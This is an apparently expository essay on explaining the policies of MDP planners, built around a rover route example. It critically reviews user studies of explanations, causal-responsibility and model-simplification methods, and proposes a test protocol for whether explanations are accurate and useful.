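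The answer also needs to specify which plan was simulated. The rollout times cluster just above 20.15 hours, the length of the plan without surveying detours. The planner adds these detours later, using the time left between the 90th percentile of the travel time and the 24-hour limit. If the detours used all of that time, about one trip in ten would be late. A scientist who heard "99.5%" could easily assume that the figure applied to the full plan, including detours.

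### Why "why" questions are harder

Ho and colleagues also asked the same questions in different words. The assistant was consistently accurate when it looked up a fact, ran a plan with new conditions or assessed a risk. When asked about "buffer", "slack" or "remaining margin", it always gave the correct number of hours but did not always show the arithmetic.

The assistant gave inconsistent explanations when users asked questions such as "why does the path do this?" and "how does this work?" The planner chooses candidate drill sites using a weighted sum of their estimated scientific value and the uncertainty of that estimate. When asked how the planner weighs ice concentration against uncertainty, the assistant sometimes gave the right formula and sometimes said that the planner ranks sites by value and uses uncertainty only to break ties.

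For a lookup or risk check, a tool returns the answer and the LLM only has to report it. None of the action tools returns the reason for a choice, so the LLM has to infer one from code and documents. According to Ho and colleagues, the assistant's unfaithful answers were about planner features missing from the documents it retrieved.

The prompt makes this harder by forbidding any mention of value estimates, reward functions or future rollouts. This rule is meant to keep the language familiar to scientists, but the planner chooses its route by estimating future rewards. It gains reward for completing tasks and loses reward for travel time and for getting close to the deadline. A tool could return these amounts for the chosen route and an alternative, labelled "completed tasks", "travel time" and "deadline penalty". The assistant could then explain the choice in familiar words without guessing.

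## Testing whether an explanation is accurate and useful

An assistant can report every number correctly and still leave a scientist unable to judge the plan, so tests of an explanation should check what people can do with it as well as what it contains. Four questions need separate tests, because an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

| Question | A test in the ravine example |
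|---|---|
| Do the numbers match the planner? | Recalculate the 4.75 hours and the one-in-eight chance of a rescue |
| Can users predict the policy in new states? | Ask where a rover dropped on the first ridge cell will go |
| Can users tell whether the plan suits their own goals? | Tell them what a late arrival costs and ask whether the ravine is still the best route |
| Do users rely on the planner only when they should? | Let them accept or override its recommendations, some of which are wrong |

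Asking people which explanation they prefer or how much they trust it doesn't answer any of these questions, but much of the published evidence consists of such ratings.

### Checking the numbers

The first test should be to recalculate every number in the explanation, because this needs no participants. The explainer uses the flow equations where possible and a new batch of rollouts otherwise, since reusing the original rollouts would reproduce their sampling error.

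An estimate from rollouts will rarely match the exact figure. With 1,000 rollouts, the estimated share of trips that need a rescue has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. If the true share is 12.5%, an estimate of 11.6% is within normal sampling error, but 9% is more than three standard errors away and probably indicates a bug. Someone who checks a hundred numbers should expect about five to fall outside their 95% margins by chance.

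Some explanations replace the policy with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. The explainer should check how often the tree's action matches the policy's. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) and *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) both used trees that matched at least 99% of the time.

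That figure depends on how much each state counts. The rover can be in eight states before it reaches the goal. A tree that is wrong only at Start matches the policy in seven of them, or 87.5%, but describes the wrong route for every trip. Weighting the states by visit frequency lowers its score to 58%. A tree that is wrong only at the first ridge cell scores 87.5% unweighted and 100% weighted, because the rover never goes there from Start. Both figures are worth reporting because the weighted one describes ordinary trips and the unweighted one gives some warning of errors elsewhere.

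An explanation can leave out important information even if all its numbers are accurate. For example, Khan and colleagues' shortest explanation of the ravine route doesn't mention the risk of getting stuck.

### Predicting the policy in new states

Someone who understands a policy should be able to say what it will do in states the explanation did not show. Asking about the states it showed may only test memory. The first ridge cell is a good one to ask about because an ordinary visit map leaves it blank, and a reader could easily assume that a rover already on the ridge would stay there.

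Narayanan and colleagues compared two kinds of decision tree. Participants saw an agent in a 20-by-20 maze and predicted its next move from five options. A "complete" tree gave an action at the end of every branch. A "contrastive" tree gave an action only where the agent departed from a simple policy that the participants had memorised, and had an instruction to follow that policy everywhere else. Small trees had four or five endpoints and large ones had nine or ten.

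The analysis covered 51 people, who each answered eight questions. Narayanan and colleagues had told them to put accuracy before speed, and most answers were correct, so response time was the main measure.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete |
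| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Participants also found the complete tree easier whenever it was small, and the contrastive tree did not do significantly better on any measure. (For two large trees, the main text gives a p-value of 0.007 for the difference in time and the appendix gives 0.00007. The reported t statistic of −4.33 fits the appendix.)

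This is decent evidence against making people remember one policy to understand another. It is not evidence against answering "why not the ridge?", because the trees did not show the consequences of either policy. The study also had no group without an explanation. Participants could look at the tree while they answered, so the study measured how easily they could look up an action.

Narayanan and colleagues excluded another 36 of the 87 people recruited because they failed the practice questions twice. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not apply to the general population, but say real users would probably get more training. Excluding these people is reasonable for comparing two formats, but someone deciding whether to give operators a decision tree should know that 41% of these recruits couldn't use one reliably after brief instructions.

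### Judging whether the plan suits the user

An operator could correctly predict that the rover will take the ravine without realising that this is a poor choice when the deadline is strict. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* tests this kind of judgement directly.

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan asked people to imagine sending a robot across a building with a package. Each participant received a set of preferences in dollars, such as $1 for each second of travel, and judged whether the robot's plan was the best available for those preferences. The plan was the best available in half the scenarios, and in the rest the robot had planned with different priorities.

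Each participant judged three plans. The control group of 49 people saw the robot's route on a map, with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw one to three alternative routes, with an explanation of what the robot would gain and lose by taking each.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 7.1. The paper's discussion says that people with explanations were "3.8 times more likely to be correct", but this confuses odds with probabilities. Converting the regression results gives these approximate probabilities for a typical participant and question:

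| | Plan suits the preferences | Plan does not suit them |
|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 68% | 44% |
| With the explanation | 89% | 75% |

Without an explanation, people were no better than chance at recognising an unsuitable plan, yet they were about as confident as when the plan was suitable. An operator who sees only the planned route and its expected results could easily make the same mistake. This result is the strongest evidence that explaining trade-offs helps users, although people who had the explanation still failed to recognise one unsuitable plan in four.

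The study does not establish which part of the explanation helped. The control group could only imagine other routes, while the explained group saw alternatives and could work out their costs. A third group shown the same alternatives in a plain table would show whether the robot's sentences added anything. The participants were also experienced online workers who had passed a qualification test. Few real users could put a dollar value on each of their preferences.

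Amitai and colleagues tested whether COViz, their display of one-step alternatives, helps people understand an agent's preferences. They compared it with reward decomposition, which divides an action's expected value into types of reward, and with the two combined. The combination significantly improved participants' performance. This makes sense because COViz shows what happens after each action, while reward decomposition shows how much each consequence matters to the agent. But the result may not apply to alternatives that last several steps, such as staying on the ridge.

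### Relying on the planner only when it is right

An explanation can increase trust without improving decisions. Suppose half of a planner's recommendations are right. If operators accept 60% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones, they are right half the time. If an explanation raises both rates to 90%, they trust the planner more but are still right half the time. If it instead leads them to accept 90% of the good recommendations and 30% of the bad ones, they are right 80% of the time. A study of reliance therefore has to include bad recommendations and report the two acceptance rates separately.

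The course-advice study did not do this. In 26 of 111 cases, students initially disagreed with the recommendation, and in nine of those the explanation changed their minds. Khan and colleagues count this in the explanations' favour. But the study did not include any recommendations known to be bad, so we can't tell whether those nine students were right to change their minds.

In the other 17 cases, students kept disagreeing mostly because they wanted a more elaborate model. Students in the study asked for advice that considered their interests, career plans and course difficulty. A test that counts changed minds as successes would count those who still disagreed as failures, even though they may have understood the planner best, since they had noticed that its goals did not match theirs.

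Sukkerd and colleagues came closer to measuring justified reliance by combining confidence with correctness. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 4, and the rating counted as positive if their answer was correct and negative if it was wrong. The group that received explanations scored 1.72 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 1.03 to 2.42.

This score penalises confident mistakes, but it is a poor measure of whether people know how reliable their own answers are. Someone with a 60% chance of being right would get 0.2 times their confidence rating on average, so they would score highest by claiming complete confidence. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the squared difference between the probability a person states and the outcome (1 if they were right, 0 if they were wrong), so lower scores are better. Someone who is right 75% of the time averages 0.19 by stating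 75% and 0.25 by stating 100%.

Neither study required participants to act on a recommendation. A direct test of reliance would have them accept or override the planner's recommendation and pay them a bonus that depends on the result.

### What ratings and preferences measure

Ratings can identify confusing displays and show whether people would be willing to use a tool, but they are much weaker evidence that people learned anything from an explanation.

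Thirty-seven students each rated explanations of three recommendations from the course adviser. They found 59% of the explanations understandable without further information and believed 76% were accurate. They said 71% of the explanations gave them extra information that helped them decide, but they wanted more information in 69% of cases. About nine in ten students said they would use the system before meeting an adviser.

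The study had no control group and did not ask the students what the explanations meant. The effective sample is also smaller than 111 ratings, because a student who found one explanation confusing probably found the others confusing too. The margin of error for the 59% figure is about 9 percentage points if every rating is independent and about 16 if each student counts only once.

The 82-person survey by van der Waa and colleagues measured only preferences. Participants favoured explanations of the whole policy and tended to want plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that this may not generalise, because their grid was so simple that the best next action was usually obvious. Participants may therefore have found explanations of single actions trivial.

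In the study by Chen and colleagues, 100 participants rated seven kinds of explanation for a robot's routes on three maps. One kind gave no explanation, and others listed the robot's moves with or without reasons. Adding a reason, such as "because it leads to the shortest route", raised participants' ratings of their understanding and trust. Explaining only the most critical moves lowered their understanding, and 58% preferred the full list of moves, while 26% preferred the shorter version.

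The combined explanation covered only the critical moves but gave reasons for them. According to the results section, it did not increase understanding as expected, despite the abstract's claim that the contrastive explanations can help to do so. It took people less time than the full list. The statistical tests treat all 2,100 ratings as independent, although each person gave 21 of them, which can make the differences look more certain than they are.

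More basically, a false reason might have raised the ratings just as much. Researchers could check this by giving some participants a placebo explanation with a plausible but irrelevant reason. If it gets the same ratings as the real one, the ratings do not show that people learned why the planner chose the route.

The highest ratings come from a test of PolicyExplainer, an interface by Mishra and colleagues with eight linked panels. The panels show the agent's states, actions, values and a sample run, and the user can ask three kinds of question:

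- "Why?" returns the conditions in a decision tree that lead to the agent's action.
- "Why not?" compares those conditions with the ones for the most similar state in which the agent takes the other action.
- "When?" returns the three sets of conditions that most often lead to an action.

In the ravine example, this method couldn't answer "why not the ridge?", because there is no state in which the policy takes the ridge.

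Ten computer science students tried PolicyExplainer and a simpler interface that gave text explanations using a method from 2017. All ten preferred PolicyExplainer and rated it 6 or 7 out of 7 for being easy to understand, increasing their trust and requiring little mental effort. The text was so hard to follow that participants sometimes gave up. In the trials they completed, they took an average of 40 seconds to understand a "why?" answer with PolicyExplainer and 98 seconds with the text. For "when?" answers, both took about 56 seconds.

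These times are hard to interpret because the clock stopped when participants said they understood, and nobody checked whether they did. The pictures were also compared with weak text. A current language model could turn the same conditions into short, readable sentences, so the study provides little evidence about whether pictures are better than good text.

Mishra and colleagues also showed PolicyExplainer to three HIV researchers, using an agent that recommends drug treatments. All three found it easy to use, and one suggested showing confidence values instead of Q-values. Mishra and colleagues conclude that visual explanations increased trust, including among domain experts, but they did not test whether the HIV researchers could spot a bad recommendation. An interface that increases trust in a medical agent without helping people notice its mistakes could do harm.

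### Newer evidence and missing comparisons

In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) tested directions that participants wrote to help a partner find treasure on a map, rather than explanations of a planner's policy.

The design is still a good model for testing policy explanations. Fifty people wrote 1,200 messages for 24 maps. A program then simulated someone following each message and ranked the messages as good, medium or bad. Another 150 people navigated with messages of each quality, and 50 navigated without any. People with messages took routes that were 7.7 steps shorter on average than those of people without them. Among people with messages, each increase in quality was associated with routes about 3.7 steps shorter. The group without messages took part in a separate experiment, so some of the 7.7-step difference could be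 due to differences between the participants.

A separate group rated how helpful the messages were. Better messages consistently received higher ratings, but the number of steps they saved varied from map to map, which ratings alone would not have shown.

Zhou and colleagues used a language model to interpret the messages for their simulated listener, but the listener's success did not always match people's ratings. Nineteen messages worked well for the simulated listener but people rated them low or moderate, while 15 had the opposite result. Simulated listeners may help screen explanations, but they are not a good substitute for human participants.

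Most of the evidence about policy explanations predates assistants that let users question a planner in their own words. Khan and colleagues' study is more than a decade old, and the COViz study dates from 2023. A better language model could change the result of the PolicyExplainer comparison, which depends heavily on the quality of the text. It wouldn't change people's ability to compare trade-offs, which is what Sukkerd and colleagues' results mainly depend on. None of these studies repeats an earlier one, so each finding rests on a single experiment, often with a small grid or maze.

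None of these studies isolates the effect of a visit map or a risk summary either. Sukkerd and colleagues added alternative routes, figures and sentences all at once. PolicyExplainer's ten users rated its features separately, and all of them found the views of individual states and sample runs particularly helpful, but they all had the whole interface. The bus-arrival experiments did isolate the effects of different risk displays, but participants did not have to understand a policy, so we can't assume the same displays would help an operator predict or judge what a planner does.

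### A test protocol for the ravine example

Comparing a complete explanation with no explanation can't separate the effects of its parts. A better design gives different combinations of those parts to randomly assigned groups:

| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| 1 | The recommended action only |
| 2 | The action and eight random rollouts |
| 3 | The action, the rollouts and a visit map |
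| 4 | The action, the rollouts and a risk summary |
| 5 | The action, the rollouts, a visit map and a risk summary |

Each participant should get a new set of random rollouts, or the results may depend on one unusual set. About a third of participants will see no rescue among their eight runs, as would happen to many people who watched a few runs of the real policy. All groups learn the rules of the problem first, including how long a rescue takes. The test then proceeds as follows:

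1. Check all the numbers before recruiting anyone.
2. Ask participants to predict the policy in states they have not seen. For example, where will a rover on the first ridge cell go, and how likely is it to need a rescue? The correct answers are "into the ravine" and "one in eight".
3. Give them a goal and ask whether the planned route suits it. Suppose each trip costs $1 an hour plus a fine for missing the 12-hour deadline. The ravine costs $4.75 plus one-eighth of the fine on average, and staying on the ridge costs $6, so the ravine is cheaper only if the fine is below $10. Half the questions should use a low fine, such as $2, and half a high one, such as $40.
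4. Let them accept or override the recommendation, with a bonus for the better choice. In half the cases, show a log in which 25 of the last 100 ravine trips needed a rescue, instead of the one in eight that the planner assumes. If the log is representative and the average driving time has not changed, the ravine takes 7.25 hours on average, so participants should choose the ridge. In the other cases, the log should agree with the planner.
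5. Ask for ratings of trust and preference last, so that they can't influence the other answers.

The number of people needed depends on how large an improvement the study has to detect. For two groups that each answer one question, a standard approximation gives the number per group as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares of correct answers. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 80% takes about 80 people per group, while detecting one from 60% to 70% takes about 355. A study with ten people per group can reliably detect only very large effects.

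The design in the table uses participants efficiently because the same 160 people test both the map and the risk summary. With 40 people in each of groups 2 to 5, 80 people see each one and 80 do not. Pooling the groups this way assumes that the map helps about as much with the risk summary as without it. Measuring whether the two work better together would take a much larger sample. Comparing groups 1 and 2 to find out what the rollouts add would involve only 40 people on each side, enough to reliably detect an improvement from 60% to about 87%.

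Asking each person several questions makes the estimates more precise, but the analysis must then allow for differences between people and between questions, as Sukkerd and colleagues' analysis did. Researchers should decide before the study whom to exclude, and report the results with and without those people. If the explanation is meant for rover operators, at least some participants should be rover operators.

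## What rollouts and visit maps leave out about the planner's reasons

A participant could pass every test in that protocol without knowing the planner's objectives. Rollouts show what a policy does but not the rationale for it, meaning the objectives, beliefs and comparisons that led the planner to choose it. Very different rationales can produce identical runs.

### One set of runs, many objectives

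The ravine planner counts a rescue as 20 hours because that is how long the rover waits. Whoever chose that number could have picked a higher one to reflect the expense of sending a crew, or a lower one because a waiting rover uses little power. Call the planner's penalty for getting stuck c, and suppose the actual wait stays at 20 hours.

As before, the break-even value of c at Start is 30 hours, since the ravine route takes 2.25 + 0.125c hours and staying on the ridge takes 6. At the first ridge cell, descending also takes 2.25 + 0.125c hours but staying takes only 5, so the planner's choice there changes when c reaches 22 hours.

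| Planner's cost of getting stuck | At Start | At the first ridge cell | Runs from Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 22 hours | take the ravine | descend | ravine trips |
| Between 22 and 30 hours | take the ravine | stay on the ridge | the same ravine trips |
| Above 30 hours | take the ridge | stay on the ridge | 6-hour ridge trips |

All the planners in the first two rows produce the same rollouts from Start, and therefore the same visit map and spread of trip times, but they may have little else in common. A planner with c at zero ignores rescues. If c were negative, the planner would gain from each rescue, and it would still take the ravine because the rover can't get stuck anywhere else. A planner whose only aim was to arrive within 5 hours would also take the ravine, because the rover arrives in time on 87% of trips that way and never does by the full ridge route.

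A cost map does better than a visit map here, provided the explainer uses the planner's own costs, because the stuck state would be much darker at c = 29 than at c = 5. Even then, a reader has to look at the costs themselves to learn why the planner accepts the risk. (A single Q-value hides even more, since different futures can add up to the same number.)

These differences start to matter when conditions change. Suppose the nearest rescue crew goes on leave and a rescue now takes 40 hours. After replanning, a planner that uses the actual waiting time will switch to the ridge, while one with a fixed cost of 5 will keep sending rovers into the ravine. The operators could have found this out beforehand by changing the waiting time, replanning and comparing the new rollouts with the old ones. Rollouts from several versions of a problem can reveal much about a planner's reasons that rollouts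 from one version can't.

The first two rows differ only at the first ridge cell, which no run from Start visits. A rover that starts there descends into the ravine if c is 20 but stays on the ridge if c is 25. Starting some rollouts from that cell reveals which row applies but can't distinguish a cost of 5 from a cost of 21.

### Wrong models and short searches

Suppose the true chance of getting stuck in the ravine is 0.2 an hour instead of 0.1, and the chance of getting through is 0.6. One trip in four then needs a rescue, and the average trip takes 1 + (1 + 0.2 × 20) / 0.8 = 7.25 hours. The ridge is faster by more than an hour, but ravine trips in rollouts from the planner's model will still average about 4.75 hours.

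Those rollouts still accurately reflect the planner's model, so they can help operators find the error, but only by comparison with real trips. The rollouts predict about 5 rescues in 40 trips. If 40 real trips needed 10 rescues, the operators would have good reason to doubt the model, because a true risk of one in eight would produce at least that many only about 2% of the time.

The planner can also have the right model and costs but calculate badly. Suppose it looks only three steps ahead. The first three steps through the ravine average 1, 1 and 2.2 hours, for a total of 4.2. It counts only 3 hours for the ridge, because the search stops before the last three cells. It therefore takes the ridge, and the same mistake keeps it there at the next cell. Looking five steps ahead would be enough to correct the choice.

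Anyone who watched this rover take the safe route every time might well conclude that the planner was cautious. A planner with a penalty above 30 hours for getting stuck would produce identical runs. So would one that relied on a learned estimate of the ravine's value, if that estimate was more than 1.25 hours too high.

| Why the planner takes the ridge | How to check |
|---|---|
| It counts getting stuck as more than 30 hours | Set the cost to 20 and replan |
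| It looks only three steps ahead | Lengthen the search to five steps |
| It overestimates the time from the ravine | Start rollouts in the ravine and compare their average with the estimate |

Bad luck in a small MCTS search can also cause some ridge trips, and the viewer couldn't see that cause in the rollouts. With only ten simulations of the ravine, their average exceeds 6 hours about one time in three.

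### Finding the variables that caused an action

Changing one number and replanning is a simple causal test. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, a 2025 journal paper by Nashed, Mahmud, Goldman and Zilberstein, does this systematically. The method writes out the equations that produce the policy and treats the costs, transition probabilities, state variables or future values in them as possible causes. An algorithm called Mean RESP then gives each possible cause a responsibility score. To score the cost of getting stuck, it would do the following:

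1. Try every other cost in an allowed range and work out the planner's action each time.
2. Calculate the share of the range that changes the action. If this is above zero, it is the score.
3. Otherwise, change one other variable as well, such as the chance of getting stuck, and repeat the test. Changes to the other variable that alter the action by themselves count as zero.
4. Average the results and divide by two, because the cost needed help from one other variable.
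5. If the score is still zero, try two other variables and divide by three, and so on.

If the allowed costs are whole numbers from 0 to 60 hours, the action changes for costs of 31 and above, which gives the cost a score of 0.49. If the range stops at 25, no cost changes the action by itself. But if the chance of getting stuck also rises to 0.14 an hour and the chance of getting through falls to 0.66, the planner stays in the ravine at a cost of 20 and switches to the ridge at a cost of 25. So the cost still counts as a cause, with a lower score.

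The score depends heavily on the range of hours allowed. If the upper limit were 100 hours, the score would be 0.69, even with the same planner. An explainer who reports these scores should also give the range, but the point at which the action changes (30 hours) would probably be more useful to an operator than either score.

The paper's case study shows how the same action can have different causes. A robot on a grid can reach four goals with different rewards and can stop for repairs. When each repair subtracts 1 point, the rewards for the first and third goals cause the robot to move left at one junction. When each repair adds 2 points, it still moves left, but only the third goal's reward is a cause. The first goal no longer matters because the robot now plans to stay near the service point and collect repair rewards indefinitely.

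The paper presents this as an example of finding a possible mistake in the objective. It also shows well how one action can have two rationales, but a developer would have to notice that a goal was missing from the list of causes. In rollouts, the developer would see the robot going back for repair after repair, which is much harder to miss. The causal analysis is more useful afterwards, for finding out which rewards affect the choice.

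Another scenario is harder to understand from rollouts. After moving left, the robot most often reaches the second goal, which carries a 50-point penalty. A visit map would highlight that goal, so a reader might think the robot was aiming for it. The method instead identifies the first goal, worth 80 points, as the largest contributor to the value of moving left. It follows the future states that account for the largest share of that value, which is similar to reading a cost map instead of a visit map.

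The exact method takes a lot of computation because it considers every combination of candidate variables. Each extra variable at least doubles the number of combinations, and each new cost or probability requires working out the action again. A faster version samples combinations at random. The paper proves that this version never identifies a false cause, but it can miss a real one. The chance of missing a cause with a true score of ρ after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. Ten samples will almost certainly find a cause with a score of 0.5, but the chance of missing one with a score of 0.01 could be as high as 37% even after 100 samples.

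The method can explain why the rover entered the ravine but not why it got stuck there, since that was chance. If a neural network represents the policy, the method can test how changing the state changes the action, but it can't meaningfully test costs and probabilities that the network doesn't represent explicitly. The equations also describe a planner that solves its model properly. Applied to the planner that looks three steps ahead, they would predict the ravine when the rover actually takes the ridge. Explaining that choice would require equations for the search itself, with its depth as a variable.

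Within those limits, a causal test could give a language-model assistant a tool that returns a reason. The lunar mission assistant had no such tool.

### Simplifying the model

Knowing that the penalty for getting stuck matters may not help someone who can't follow the calculation. In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025) give the user a smaller problem that is still sufficient to answer the question. In their example, a robot chef says it can't bake a cake. The full reason involves a complicated plan for moving around a kitchen, but the user needs to know only that the robot has no whisk, so it couldn't make the batter even if every movement succeeded.

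Their method first turns the question into a claim about what is impossible, such as "no policy takes less than a certain time on average" or "no policy can reach the goal". It then looks for the simplest model in which that claim is still true, using four kinds of simplification:

- removing details of the state, and using the lowest cost when several outcomes become indistinguishable
- letting the planner choose the outcome of each action, as if it could control its luck
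- replacing the goal with an earlier point that every successful run must reach
- removing facts and actions that can't come into play from the starting state

None of the four changes makes the problem harder, so a target that is out of reach in the simplified problem is also out of reach in the real one. Sreedharan and colleagues prove this and add a sample run to the explanation to help the user see why the target is impossible.

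In the ravine example, suppose an operator asks why the average trip can't take less than 2 hours. The program can let the planner choose how each uncertain event turns out, and the fastest trip still takes 2 hours. It can therefore answer, without using probabilities, "because it takes 2 hours even when nothing goes wrong." If the operator asks why the average can't be 4 hours, the same simplification fails, because a trip where nothing goes wrong takes only 2 hours. The explanation then has to include the risk of getting stuck.

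To answer "why not stay on the ridge?", the program could replace the goal with the last ridge cell. The rover takes 5 hours to get there, which is already more than the ravine's average of 4.75. This argument is valid and very easy to check, but it leaves out the one-in-eight chance of a rescue, which is probably what worried the operator. The simplification keeps only what is needed to justify the planner's choice by the planner's own measure, so, like Khan and colleagues' shortest explanations, it needs a separate statement of the risk.

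Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method with 180 people, who read a dialogue about a trip to an airport. In the dialogue, the system estimated the journey time and the traveller asked why the trip couldn't take an hour. Participants then had to work out how to make the journey faster. One group received the fully simplified explanation, another the complete model, and each of the other four an explanation with one simplification missing.

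| | Fully simplified | Complete model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the explanation | 1,493 characters | 4,596 characters |
| People included in the analysis | 27 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Gave at least one correct answer | 22 | 18 |
| Average time of those who did | 238 seconds | 394 seconds |
| Satisfied with the explanation | 85% | 90% |

(The paper gives no unit for the times, but seconds fit the 15-minute limit.)

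The difference in time is statistically significant, but the evidence for better understanding is weaker. The paper describes a drastic fall in the number of correct answers with the complete model, but among the people in the analysis, 86% answered correctly with the complete model and 81% with the simplified one. The fall comes from the nine people in the complete-model group who ran out of time or failed a question about the instructions. Among everyone recruited, the shares are 60% and 73%, a difference too small to be convincing with groups of 30.

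Much of the time saved could also come from having less to read, since the complete explanation is about 500 words longer. But length doesn't explain the whole difference, because people given an explanation that kept irrelevant actions took longer (370 seconds) than people given a much longer one that kept all the details of the state (300 seconds). Irrelevant actions seem to be particularly distracting, so removing them is probably worthwhile even when it doesn't shorten the text much.

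Finding the right simplification can take far longer than planning. On one set of transport problems, solving the original model took an average of 534 seconds, and the search for a simpler one took more than three hours. On a set of block-stacking problems, solving took about one second and the search took 1.8 hours. The search was much faster on other problems, including a set of lift-scheduling problems that took 58 seconds to solve and 10 seconds to simplify. Anyone who expects to answer questions live would need to test the search on the actual problem first.

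The method also assumes that the planner found the best policy for its model. It can help a user who knows the same facts as the planner but can't do the same calculation. It can't show that the planner's search was too short. If the ravine's true risk is twice the planner's figure, the simplified model will repeat the error and make it easier to believe.

### Inferring aims from behaviour

Both of these methods need a model of the decision problem or at least access to the policy. Intention-aware policy graphs can work from a record of what the agent did, so they also suit agents whose objectives nobody can read. The explainer groups similar states, counts how often the agent moves from one group to another, and draws the results as a graph. Someone then lists aims that the agent might have, and the program calculates the probability of fulfilling each aim from each group of states:

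I(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × I(s′)

I(s) is 1 where the agent has fulfilled the aim and 0 where it can no longer do so. P is the share of observed moves from s that lead to s′. If I(s) is above a chosen threshold, the explainer reports that the agent intends to fulfil that aim.

With enough runs of the ravine policy, the probability x of reaching the goal without a rescue is given by x = 0.7 + 0.2x, so it is 87.5%, and the probability of being rescued is 12.5%. With a threshold of 50%, the explainer would conclude that the rover intends to reach the goal unaided and doesn't intend to be rescued. If the rover then got stuck, the probability of reaching the goal unaided would fall to zero, and the explainer could report that this aim had failed.

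That reading seems sensible for the planner in the example, but it would be the same for the planner that gains from rescues, even though getting rescued is one of that planner's aims. The graph would exclude that aim because the rover seldom achieves it. The method substitutes what the agent usually achieves for what the planner was trying to achieve, and these differ when the agent gambles on an unlikely reward.

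The calculation takes little computation once the graph exists. Most of the effort goes into deciding how to group the states, which aims to list and where to set the threshold. The program can't find an aim that nobody listed, and runs from Start provide no information about the first ridge cell. These graphs are most useful for checking whether behaviour serves a stated purpose, and are much weaker evidence of what the purpose is.

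### When consequences are enough

Many operators would reply that they care what will happen to the rover, not why the planner chose the route, and for a single trip they are often right. An operator with a 12-hour deadline needs to know how often each route misses it. Whether the planner counted getting stuck as 5 hours or 25 makes no difference to that trip.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people are less interested in the planner's costs and probabilities. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2023) showed 189 people clips of a simulated car and asked them to rank seven explanations of its actions, four from the paper's causal method and three from older methods. Among the causal explanations, people preferred those that cited the current situation or future states to those that cited rewards or transition probabilities.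 An older method that cited the current situation also ranked above the causal explanations based on rewards and probabilities, which suggests that the kind of information mattered as well as the method that selected it.

But current conditions such as "the right lane was empty" are reasons for an action, not consequences of it, so the study doesn't show that people want only consequences. It also measured which explanations people thought would help, not whether they did help. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* describes a second study, in which about 200 people imagined being either a passenger or a driver who could take control. The two groups rated explanations based on future states differently, but their ratings of the other three types showed no statistically significant difference. What people want from an explanation may therefore depend on whether they can act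 on it.

Showing someone a policy's simulated consequences is enough when they are choosing between known options, the conditions match those in the simulation, and the model's predictions have matched real trips. The consequences must also include everything the person cares about. The course adviser's model left out career plans, so no number of rollouts could have covered them.

A developer needs to know a planner's reasons in order to repair it. The three planners that took the ridge produced identical trips, but one may need different costs, another a longer search, and the third a better value estimate. If the developer changes the costs to correct a search error, the rover could take the ravine on this trip but make a worse decision elsewhere.

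Reasons also matter to someone who approves a planner for decisions that nobody will review individually. If an operator plans to send rovers through a hundred ravines, good rollouts from one ravine are weak evidence about the rest. The operator should know how the planner scores a rescue, where its probabilities came from and how far ahead it plans. The operator should then vary each of these to see which decisions change.
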